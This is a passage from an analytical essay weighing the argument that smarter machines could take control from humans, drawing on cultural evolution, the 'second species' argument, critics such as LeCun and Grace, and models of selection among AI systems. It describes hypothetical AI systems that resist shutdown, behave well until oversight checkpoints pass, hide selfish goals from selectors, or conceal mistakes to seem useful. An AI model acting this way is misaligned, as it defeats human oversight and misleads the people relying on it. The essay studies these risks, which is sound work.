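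Henrich and colleagues answer that the relevant number is how many people exchange information, including people in neighbouring groups, rather than a group's census population. This is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute until somebody measures that exchange. They also write that the theory depends little on Tasmania. The experiments and the mathematics make it likely that groups can hold skills no individual could, but Tasmania is poor evidence that a real society lost skills because it shrank.

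### The Earthling's secret weapon

Levy applies this research to machines. He thinks the fear of superintelligent AI rests on what he calls the Martian model, after the film in which a stranded astronaut reasons his way to survival. In that model, humans succeed because they are clever, so something cleverer would succeed more. But Franklin's men were clever and still died. Levy concludes that a machine could exceed humans in intelligence, meaning the problem-solving power of a single mind, without exceeding them in "intellectual mastery", the ability to outcompete them.

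He admits that this does not follow strictly, because humans outcompete birds without having learned to fly. A machine might do by intelligence alone what humans do by culture. For example, people look for evidence that favours their own opinions, and discussion with others corrects them. A designer could perhaps build a machine without this bias, which would not need others to correct it.

Levy replies that some mental shortcuts are unavoidable, however fast the processor, because almost anything can be relevant to a decision, even one about where to have dinner. Levy also argues that bias can be useful in a group, since each scientist searches hard for flaws in a rival's theory. A dispassionate machine working alone would lack that benefit.

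Levy sees no obstacle to machines developing their own culture, which he thinks might improve faster than ours. He is still optimistic because groups reason better when their members disagree, so machines would have a reason to keep humans thriving as a source of different ideas. Humans, in turn, could adopt the machines' inventions.

This is the weakest part of Levy's argument. A wish for different opinions would justify keeping some people, but perhaps not many, and machines might get variety more easily by training in different ways. Levy grants that machines might simulate this variety, and he does not claim to have a decisive argument. His case against the Martian model is much better, and it holds even if machines would have no use for us.

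### Minds that can carry culture

One reply to Levy is that culture depended on minds able to sustain it. Chimpanzees had as much time as humans to build up a culture, but they copied only 10% of the solutions that Herrmann's team showed them. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes a hypothesis that brains and culture grew together in a runaway process, in which larger brains could hold more skills and having more skills to learn made larger brains more useful.

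Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean species. This is some evidence that chances to learn from others also select for individual problem-solving, although a comparison of two species cannot rule out other causes.

Individual reasoning also matters among humans. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had people and simple computer programs build virtual objects. Human reasoning was important to the innovations, but groups still built more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Intelligence and culture each make the other more productive, so Levy's contrast between them is too sharp. A more intelligent machine that could also draw on a large culture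 would gain more from both.

### Machines as heirs to human culture

Machines already draw on shared human culture. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models begin with much of what people took thousands of years to work out. A commenter in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says that someone who had today's code and computing power in 1950 might not have got much out of a model, because there was no internet to train it on. This fits Levy's account of where ability comes from, but it makes that account much less reassuring, because any machine that can learn from text can draw on the same culture.

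In 2016, Levy imagined AIs picking up human culture from digitized journals, newspapers and novels. He thought this would give them an advantage over humans only in a world that had stopped changing, because stored knowledge goes out of date. But developers can train new models on new text, and a model with a search engine can look up newer information.

A more lasting limit is that some knowledge was never written down. Franklin's officers also inherited a great written culture, but they did not learn from it how to live on King William Island. An AI system that has read everything may still lack the skills people pass on only by demonstration, at least until it has bodies and teachers.

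Machines also add to what they inherit. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go with strategies that seemed alien to them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that human groups can understand machine-made strategies, pass them on and keep them under certain conditions. One condition is that the strategies are not too hard to learn. This supports Levy's hope that people will share in the machines' progress, but only for discoveries that people can understand.

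### Copies that share what they learn

Another reply is that machines can pass on knowledge far better than people can. Training a human expert takes decades, while a developer can copy a trained model exactly and run thousands of copies. In Henrich's equation, exact copying makes α zero, so the threshold disappears and a population of any size, even a population of one, keeps every skill it has.

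But exact copies do not vary, so β is zero too, which makes Δz zero and means that nothing is lost or improved. New ideas have to come from copies that do different work and draw different lessons from it. Sharing everything instantly is ideal for keeping knowledge, but it may make the copies too alike to discover as much. In the simulations of *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, closely connected groups became more skilled but maintained fewer different skills. Derex and Boyd likewise found that large populations did best when their members were only partly connected.

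Copying also transfers less knowledge than it might seem to. An AI agent (a program in which a model pursues a task by itself) records much of what it learns while working in notes and messages, which other agents must find and interpret, much as people do.

Recent experiments with groups of AI agents allow a rough test. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical patterns of human forums. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the agents hardly changed in response to one another. No agent kept its influence for long, and the agents did not establish shared points of reference.

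*Superminds Test* (2026) compared Moltbook's answers to hard questions with those of a single leading model. The agents' joint accuracy was 0.14%, roughly a hundredth of what the model achieved alone. It was this low mostly because 98.4% of posts got no comments, but even when agents did respond, they did no better together than individually. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that having many agents talk to each other does not create a culture, but weak evidence about agents assigned a common task.

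Agents did better when researchers arranged the conditions. In *TerraLingua* (2026), groups of agents in a simulated world could leave objects for others to use. They developed rules and institutions and built on earlier work when environmental pressures, limits on what each agent could think about, and the shared objects reinforced one another. Otherwise their societies collapsed or stopped developing. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models invented new languages and passed some of them on to weaker models that could not have invented them, a small version of what the Netsilik did for Amundsen. This shows that knowledge can pass between machines of unequal ability, but does not yet show improvement over many generations.

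Improvement also requires a way to discard mistakes. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) holds that an artificial population must produce new ideas, select against errors and retain successful ideas accurately enough to prevent drift. Without selection against errors, machine culture can decay. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites research on "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models represent the world less and less faithfully. So even if a model can be copied perfectly, its knowledge may not pass faithfully to new models trained on its output.

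### One machine, many machines, or people with machines

Step 3 of the evolutionary argument is the prediction that machines will have more intelligence, culture and technology than humans. If individual intelligence explained human success, one machine smarter than any person might be enough to outcompete humans. The evidence for cumulative culture suggests that the machine would need more than that, because it would be competing with everything that billions of people know and do together. Learning from human writing would narrow the gap, but people can learn from the same writing.

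A population of machines is a more credible rival, and the research on culture makes step 3 more likely. Machines that copied skills without loss, kept enough variety and tested their ideas against the world would have stronger forms of the advantages that helped humans. The agents on Moltbook came nowhere near this. But *TerraLingua* suggests that a designer can supply the missing conditions, so their absence today is weak evidence that they will stay absent. It is unclear how far such a population would surpass humans, because machines would only accumulate culture faster and better than humans do, whereas chimpanzees barely accumulate it at all.

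At present, people and machines are building a shared culture. Models are trained on data from people's choices, and their output influences what people choose next. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes AI as a source of new ideas, a channel for spreading them and a filter on which ones people see. If this continues, the party with more intelligence, culture and technology may be a company or country with many machines, and its rivals would be people with fewer.

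## Would smarter machines stand to humans as humans stand to apes?

Step 4 claims that the more capable party ends up deciding for the less capable one. Its main support is an analogy between apes facing humans and humans facing smarter machines. The strength of the analogy depends on why apes lost control of their future. If they lost it simply because humans were more capable, machines could do the same to us, but the analogy is much weaker if it also mattered that apes never owned anything humans needed.

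### The second species argument

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Human intelligence, he writes, lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. He expects AI systems to become better than people at the tasks through which people keep that control. If the systems did not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. More exactly, he thinks there is a significant chance of four things happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent them:

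1. People build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems are autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals conflict with what humans want.
4. The systems gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo gives reasons for the middle two claims in the report's conclusion. Many training methods reward a system for pursuing goals, and a goal learned on small tasks will sometimes broaden when the system is given larger ones. Human wishes are complicated, and the tools for giving a machine the right goals are inadequate.

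In step 4, the stronger party decides, "whatever it intends", but Ngo's version requires machines to have goals that clash with ours. These added requirements make his version easier to defend, but they also give opponents more premises to dispute. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and self-improvement among many AI systems to matter on the way to superintelligence, so he can accept that humans owe their success more to shared culture than to individual cleverness.

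AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, included a simpler version of the argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* in 2024. According to this version, humans dominate other animals mainly because of our superior cognitive and coordination abilities, and another "species" with abilities superior to ours would dominate us in the same way. The conclusion is that AI will dominate humans, because it will be such a species.

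The argument depends on what "abilities" means. If the word covers any mental skill, the argument is plainly false. In *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better than every human at sums but does not dominate anyone. Ngo avoids this problem by specifying the skills that people use to keep control, but then the conclusion is close to true by definition, since whoever is best at gaining and keeping control will probably have it. It is not quite a tautology, because the machines would also need some resources to start with, just as a brilliant general without an army loses to a mediocre one who has an army.

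Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He also doubts that intelligence, even combined with culture and technology, best explains the control humans have.

Members of the public were not much impressed either. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants read one of eleven arguments and rated it from 1 to 5. Before and after reading it, they estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Every argument's average rating was between 2 and 3. The second species argument raised people's estimates less than arguments about human misuse, dangerous tools and the speed of change did.

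These ratings are almost useless for judging which arguments are good. Participants rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, third most persuasive of the eleven. In the main round, 65% of participants did not change their estimate. In an earlier round with counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

### Likenesses and differences

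The two cases have much in common. One party can make plans the other cannot follow, and both want some of the same land, energy or materials. The stronger party need not hate the weaker one. But humans begin with several advantages that apes never had.

| | Apes facing humans | Humans facing smarter machines |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Apes did nothing to steer human evolution | Humans choose how to build and train the machines |
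| Inspection | Apes could not study human minds | Humans can read every number in a model, but understand only part of what the numbers do |
| Switching off | Apes had no way to stop humans | Humans can cut the power, if the machine has not prepared for it |
| Resources | Humans needed nothing that apes owned | Machines need chips, electricity and buildings that humans own |
| Warning | Apes could not foresee human power | Humans have written about the danger since Butler |
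| Copying | Humans needed many years to raise each adult | Developers can copy a trained model quickly |

Carlsmith thinks the first of these differences matters most. Chimpanzees did not design us, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI. He adds that this control may not be enough to get the results people want, and that comparisons between evolution and machine learning are "somewhat sobering" in this respect. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet produced people who use contraception. A developer who selects for one kind of behaviour may likewise get a system with a different goal.

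Humans can inspect the machines, but this helps less than it might seem to, because developers do not fully understand the mechanisms inside them. AI Impacts notes that developers do not design these mechanisms, but create modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a random system until it behaves as they wish. Still, humans can see far more of a machine's workings than chimpanzees could see of ours.

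AI Impacts quotes a 2015 reply by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the off switch. He asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had not flicked the off switch to humanity, and pretended to choke himself to show where it was. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this better. This is a good reply about a machine that is already much more capable than its owners and wants to keep running. It is less convincing before then, when the machine is still too weak to stop its owners from testing it, restricting it and switching it off.

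Because intelligent machines are easy to copy, a developer can try a correction on one copy and then apply it to all of them, but a system that escaped its owners could also multiply in a way that no early human could.

Most of the advantages humans have over machines come from what humans control, such as the power stations and the writing of training programs, and they could lose or give away that control. Apes never had such control over humans, so their case shows what can happen to a species that is outclassed from the start, but not how easily a species with a large head start could lose it.

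### Do cleverer species exterminate others?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues (2023) reject the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate less intelligent ones. They know of no case apart from humans in which this happened, but they do know of cases in which less intelligent species contributed to the extinction of more intelligent ones. For example, plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. This probably contributed to a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

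A more recent example is the brown tree snake, which reached Guam by accident around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The birds had evolved without such a predator and had no defence against it, and nobody thinks the snakes succeeded through greater general intelligence.

These cases show that a species can exterminate another without being more intelligent. The second species argument relies on a different claim, that a large enough advantage in intelligence is sufficient for extermination, and the plant and snake cases do not refute it. Humans, the only species with a very large advantage, did exterminate many others. There is therefore one ecological case that supports the argument, and no case of a species that had humanlike abilities and stayed harmless.

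Richards and colleagues next list three ways one species can wipe out another: competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the climate or habitat it depends on. They think none of these fits present AI, because people supply AI systems with their energy, chips and networks, the systems cannot hunt anyone, and their effect on the climate depends on what people choose to build.

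They argue that a superintelligent machine would notice that it needed people and would want to preserve them, as we want to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They therefore expect AI and humans to evolve towards mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. But they admit that this could change if machines ran the whole economy, including mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. A machine might then decide that people were a drain on resources.

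The comparison with plants is less reassuring than Richards and colleagues suggest. People depend on plants for oxygen but have still cleared enormous areas of forest, because they do not need every tree. One side of a mutualistic relationship can also control the other, as farmers control their sheep. So even if Richards and colleagues are right that a machine would keep people alive, people might still be subordinate to it.

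Their better argument is that a fully automated economy would take a long time to build, with "checkpoints" along the way at which people could step in. Somebody has to build each automated mine and each data centre, and robotics has improved much more slowly than software. This is true, but the competitive pressure to automate that Moravec described could keep people from stepping in even when they see a checkpoint.

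People would also have to be able to stop the machines when they wanted to. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, count the appeal to checkpoints among three common arguments against worrying about extinction by AI. They also describe the usual argument for worrying, which is that a machine would resist being switched off or corrected because either would prevent it from achieving its goal. A machine that could foresee a checkpoint might behave well until the checkpoint had passed. Richards and colleagues consider that a machine might manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend working on today's scams and misinformation, which is sensible but doesn't show that the resulting defences would work against a much better manipulator.

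*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that general intelligence may be bad for a species' survival, because any powerful problem-solver let loose in an open-ended world creates new ways to destroy itself, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The most compelling objection, according to the paper, is that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction, but it answers that no such species has yet shown it can prevent its own. If this is right, smarter machines might not stay dominant for long, but whatever destroyed them could also kill humans, who live on the same planet.

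### Must a ruler want to rule?

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the analogy confuses intelligence with the wish for power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and his co-author argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. The Decoder reports that LeCun has no doubt AI will eventually surpass humans in every domain they can handle. He still expects humans to remain the "apex species", because they will set the agenda.

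He defended this view in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He said that the smartest people do not want to dominate others, and that international politics shows they are not the ones in charge. In his view, some humans want to dominate because we are a social species with a hierarchy, while orangutans are not social and lack this drive because it would be useless to them. He added that people will set the goals of AI systems, and that nobody would buy a system built to dominate its owner.

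The interviewer made two good replies. The first was that people with an urge to dominate do end up in power, even if they are not the cleverest. So even if only a few machines had that urge, it could still determine which machines became powerful. The second was that orangutans are not the dominant species. The example raises another problem for LeCun, because orangutans, like gorillas, lost their forests to people who had no wish to rule over apes.

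*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes the same point with a simpler machine. It is replying to the writer Michael Shermer, who argued that fears of AI rest on a false analogy between human nature and computers, because computers have no emotions. A heat-seeking missile has no aggression either, but it still destroys its target. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would remove humans if it calculated that doing so would lead to more paperclips.

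LeCun is right that intelligence by itself does not produce a wish to rule. In another interview with TIME, he said that his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton mistakenly infers one from the other. But Ngo's version of the argument does not rely on that inference. It requires machines with large-scale goals that conflict with ours. LeCun's answer is that people will choose the goals, but this assumes that developers can give a machine exactly the goals they intend, which is the point in dispute.

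The interviewer also asked what would happen if a human who wanted to dominate others gave an AI that goal. LeCun expected smarter, good AIs to take down the bad ones, and compared them to today's police and armies. This might work if the good AIs had more resources and did what their owners wanted. But the outcome would then depend on a contest between machines, in which humans might play little part.

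### How large is the advantage?

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, asks whether intelligence gives a large enough advantage for any of this to happen. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), she points out that elephants do not rule gnats. She adds that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, that elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

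Grace doubts that all humans are nearly identical in ability, an obvious objection to using comparisons among them to predict what a much larger gap would do. In chess, she puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points, a measure of playing strength. The gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. Computers took about forty years to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

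Chess also shows how decisive a gap can be once it exists. A player who is D points stronger than an opponent can expect an average score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points this is 0.91, and with 800 points it is 0.99. But the formula applies to games in which both sides start with the same pieces. A strong player who gets an extra queen at the start can beat an opponent who would crush him in an even game. Humans would start their game against machines with nearly all the pieces, and nobody knows how many they could afford to lose.

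Grace separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that whoever has more control now tends to have even more later. The other is that whoever has more intelligence now tends to have more control later, even from a poor starting position. The second species argument needs the claim about intelligence, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe it in general.

How fast a small party could overtake a large one depends on the difference in growth. If humans control R times as many resources as the machines do, and the two holdings grow at steady rates g_h and g_m, the machines draw level after

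t = ln(R) / (g_m − g_h)

years. Suppose humans start with 999 times as much. If the machines' holdings grow one percentage point a year faster, they need about 690 years to catch up. If they grow 25 points faster, they need about 28 years. The rates are invented, but the example shows why it is not enough to say that intelligence helps. It has to help a great deal, or for a very long time.

Greater intelligence also has to help the machine and not just its owner. Grace expects people to sell the work of AI systems and keep the proceeds. A machine that never receives wages or profits has a growth rate of zero in this formula, however intelligent it is. People may also distrust machines whose motives they cannot check, and so give important jobs to people who use simpler AI tools. The right comparison is therefore between a machine and a person with the best available tools, and that gap may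 be smaller than the gap between a machine and a person without them.

Grace, like Levy, doubts that one clever mind can match a whole society. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which employed John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, and still needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build an atomic bomb.

Grace also notes that much the same argument applies to corporations. They pursue goals that do not match those of humanity, and they can do things far beyond any individual. They cause real harm, but people have mostly kept them under control. Someone who finds the argument convincing for AI must explain why it fails for corporations. A fair explanation is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. This answers Grace's objection only for machines that no longer need human staff.

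Grace does not take these arguments to show that AI is safe. She thinks AI systems would probably surpass people at absorbing information and coordinating, and that enough of them could take over. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but that nobody has shown disaster to be overwhelmingly likely.

### What thinking cannot speed up

Greater intelligence brings little or no advantage on some problems. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Tic-tac-toe has none, because any careful adult can play it perfectly, and the design of forks has very little.

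Weather forecasts can be improved only so much because weather is chaotic, meaning that small errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. Human societies may be partly like this. If so, even a superb planner could not reliably carry out a scheme with many steps over several years, and would have to keep adjusting it as people reacted.

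Experiments set another limit, because a scientist has to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. If a fraction s of a project consists of such waiting, and a machine does the rest k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

If half of a ten-year project is waiting, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people would still take just over five years to finish it. Grace therefore expects a burst of very fast progress where thinking was the main obstacle, but not in medicine. A machine could shorten the waiting by choosing better experiments or running many at once, but it could not eliminate it.

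A machine that has worked out how to build a better chip factory also needs metals, energy and a site, all of which somebody already owns. It can use a scarce material more efficiently or find a substitute, but it cannot create raw materials just by thinking.

Chaos, slow experiments and scarce materials limit humans too, which weakens the objection. Grace points out that a party in a competition needs only to do better than its rival. Humans cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they still dominate gorillas. These limits make a sudden takeover less likely and give people more time to respond, but they leave open whether humans or machines would prevail in the end.

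### When human societies met

Contact between unequal human societies is a useful second comparison because the societies differed in technology, disease and organisation but not in intelligence. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, although he had an army of tens of thousands nearby. The Spaniards had steel swords, horses and a few guns. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the previous emperor, and the empire had just fought a civil war over the succession. In Mexico, Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies.

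These conquests are not reassuring about AI, because machines might have better technology and organisation as well as greater intelligence. Divisions on the weaker side also seem to matter. Cortés won with the help of peoples who hated the Aztecs more than they feared him, and a machine might likewise find allies among humans who wanted to defeat other humans.

The weaker societies fared very differently. After the British settled Tasmania in 1803, violence and disease reduced its Aboriginal people from several thousand to a few hundred in about thirty years, though their descendants live there today. India lost control of its government, but most of its people survived, and it became independent in 1947. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan gave in to the threat of American warships in the 1850s, copied Western industry, and beat Russia in a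 war fifty years later.

AI Impacts finds this record somewhat reassuring, because powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonised countries have regained their independence. But counting countries leaves out peoples who never got a country back, including most of the indigenous peoples of Australia and the Americas. It also leaves out peoples who disappeared, so it is least informative about the worst outcomes.

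The societies that recovered had advantages humans might not have against machines. They could learn everything their conquerors knew, since their minds were just as good. They usually outnumbered the colonisers, whereas machines could multiply faster than people. They could appeal to the conquerors' own ideals, and many people in the colonising countries came to agree with them. Japan's strategy of adopting the stronger party's technology is the most promising for humans, who already use AI tools. It would fail if machines produced technology people could not understand or control.

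### What AI systems exceed people at, and what they own

AI systems already outperform people at many tasks, which allows a limited test of step 4. In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The result brought good publicity to the companies but no property to the models.

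In the same year, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into giving discounts. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the losses are poor evidence of what a model could do now. It is more telling that Anthropic owned the shop and could close it at any time, even though Claude made the daily decisions.

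AI systems still have no general legal right to own property in 2026, so the resources they use legally belong to people and companies. Outperforming humans at particular tasks has not made them owners, much as Grace expected. AI Impacts observes that people do not generally lose power by having software that is far better than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them.

This evidence is only a weak test of step 4, because winning a medal or running a small shop falls far short of the strict definition of a smarter machine. Ownership is also an imperfect measure of control. An agent that can spend money, write software and operate servers has some practical power over these resources even if someone else owns them, and it may use them in ways the owner never approved. The owner's legal rights help only if the owner notices such use and can still shut the agent out.

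## Would selection act on machines, and what would it favour?

Some researchers expect natural selection to spread the AI systems that are hardest to notice or shut down. If they are right, people would get little protection from an owner's ability to shut down a system that he or she notices misusing money or servers. LeCun argues that AI has no urge to dominate because it never had to evolve, but his argument would then hold only until AI systems started evolving.

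### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed what a population needs for natural selection to act on it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote his list in *The selfish machine*. In plain words, the conditions are:

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in ways that affect how many offspring they leave in turn.
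3. Unequal rates of copying: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.

The list does not mention genes or living things, so it could apply to AI at several levels. Developers copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), let users modify them, replace old models with new ones, and compete with other firms.

| | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
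| Exact copies of one model | Almost none | Nearly perfect | No copy has an advantage over another |
| Modified versions of published weights | Users adapt them for many purposes | Strong, since most of what the model learned stays | People download some versions far more than others |
| A developer's successive models | Often large | Partial | Developers build on what succeeds and drop the rest |
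| Firms | They differ in strategy and caution | Habits persist, and rivals imitate them | Some grow and others fail |

If a company runs ten thousand identical copies of a model, selection cannot act among them because they do not vary. Modified versions of published weights easily meet all three conditions for selection.

It is harder to judge whether a successor model inherits from its predecessor, because a developer may train it without reusing any of the old weights. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that inheritance requires only some resemblance between generations. Developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments, so their new models do resemble earlier ones.

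Boudry and Friederich think selection acts more weakly on AI than on most of nature. Animals inherit traits from their parents and change in small steps, while AI companies borrow ideas from rivals and make large planned leaps. The borrowing is not much of an obstacle to selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, and that resistance spreads very quickly. The planned leaps matter more, because engineers who can predict what a change will do choose a direction before any selection takes place.

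Successful firms usually grow rather than reproduce, but selection may still act on them. In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) built a computer model to support earlier philosophical work concluding that selection can occur without reproduction. But there are few leading AI developers, so their survival may depend more on luck than on small differences in caution.

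AI therefore meets Lewontin's conditions at several levels, as Boudry and Friederich accept. Wolves, poodles and sugar beet also meet these conditions, so we cannot predict from them which traits will spread.

### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and armies will adopt whatever works best. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in making unselfish ones.

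He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Male lions often kill other males' cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

In his main example for AI, one company gives its system the rule "don't break the law", and a less responsible company gives its system the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system has all the options of the first, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it will do better when breaking the law is profitable and unlikely to be noticed.

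This reasoning is sound if everything else is equal, since adding options never makes the best one worse. But other people may treat a system differently depending on the rule it follows. A bank might pay more for a system that it knows will never break the law, just as people prefer to lend money to someone who cannot run away with it. The looser rule is an advantage only if customers, courts and trading partners cannot tell the systems apart or do not care.

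Hendrycks suggests several traits that could spread among AI systems. One is being useful, and another is merely seeming useful, because people often reward answers that match what they already believe. A system that is awkward to switch off will probably stay in service longer. A system that gains money and influence will be better at its owner's tasks, so the owner has more reason to keep it.

He also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors taught themselves and played far better, but their makers understood them less. Language models then acquired abilities that nobody had planned, including knowledge of how to make weapons. This shows that developers will give up some safety, in this case the ability to understand a system, to get better performance.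 It is weaker evidence that AI systems will be selfish, because a system can be impossible to understand without doing anything to spread itself.

Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. He writes that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. By that standard combine harvesters are selfish too, since farmers bought more of them as farm workers lost their jobs. Selection could easily favour selfishness in this broad sense without producing machines that resist being switched off.

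Hendrycks has a better answer to Levy's hope that machines would keep humans around for their different opinions. He agrees that varied groups often make better decisions, but adds that this holds only if the members are good enough to contribute. He writes that a jury may be wiser than a single expert, but not if some of the jurors are toddlers.

### Breeders and docility

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He shows that selection acts on AI by using Lewontin's broad definition, which includes artificial selection, in which a breeder or buyer decides which variants to copy. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of selection without a breeder.

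Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience, and owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding, so a dog that was selfish in Hendrycks's sense would leave fewer descendants than a docile one. People likewise decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to weed out systems that look deceitful or power-seeking.

They do not claim that this makes AI safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Such systems would be domesticated in the technical sense, because people would control their reproduction, but they would still be dangerous.

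An intelligent system might work out which traits its selectors want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the objection assumes what it should explain. This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone creates selfish AI. But natural selection never explains how a new variant first arises. If a training accident produced one slightly selfish system that hid its selfishness well, selection could spread the trait.

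### What a buyer's dislike can do

Suppose one variant of an AI system has 1% of the market. It conceals its mistakes, so it seems more useful than it is, and buyers copy it at 1.1 times the rate of its honest rivals. By the formula for selective value, the ratio of its market share to theirs grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, and it reaches half the market after about 48 rounds.

Now suppose that some buyers find out and dislike the trait enough to cut its copying by 12%. Its fitness becomes

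1.10 × 0.88 = 0.97

and it declines. After 48 rounds it has about 0.2% of the market. Any penalty above 1 − 1/1.10, or about 9%, is enough to make it decline, while a penalty of 8% would only slow its rise. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) Hendrycks's conclusion and Boudry and Friederich's can therefore follow from nearly the same market.

Much then depends on who imposes the penalty. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition made flying safer because customers wanted safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because their own lives are at risk. A company that buys an AI system to mislead other people may profit from the trait that harms them. Such a buyer won't penalize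 the trait, so the penalty has to come from regulators or courts.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. Boudry and Friederich note that early critics expected competition to erode nuclear safety standards, but that the standards rose instead. They also admit that reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while an AI system with many uses can go wrong in ways nobody has listed.

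Buyers also have to see the trait. If they detect it in a fraction d of cases, the variant's average fitness is

1.10 × (1 − 0.12d)

which is below 1 only if d is greater than about 76%. A buyer who spots two concealments out of three is therefore still helping the trait to spread.

Even this is optimistic, because some versions will be easier to detect than others. Suppose buyers always catch nine-tenths of the concealing systems and never catch the rest. The detectable ones die out, but the hidden ones start with 0.1% of the market and reach half of it after about 72 rounds. The penalty has delayed the trait by only 24 rounds, and the concealing systems that remain are the ones buyers never catch.

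The length of a round also matters. Hendrycks imagines generations of AI passing in minutes, but while people choose which systems to copy, selection can go no faster than their decisions. If customers review their contracts every three months, 48 rounds take twelve years, and regulators have time to respond. The same 48 rounds would take two days if systems copied themselves every hour without supervision.

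### Selection on models already in use

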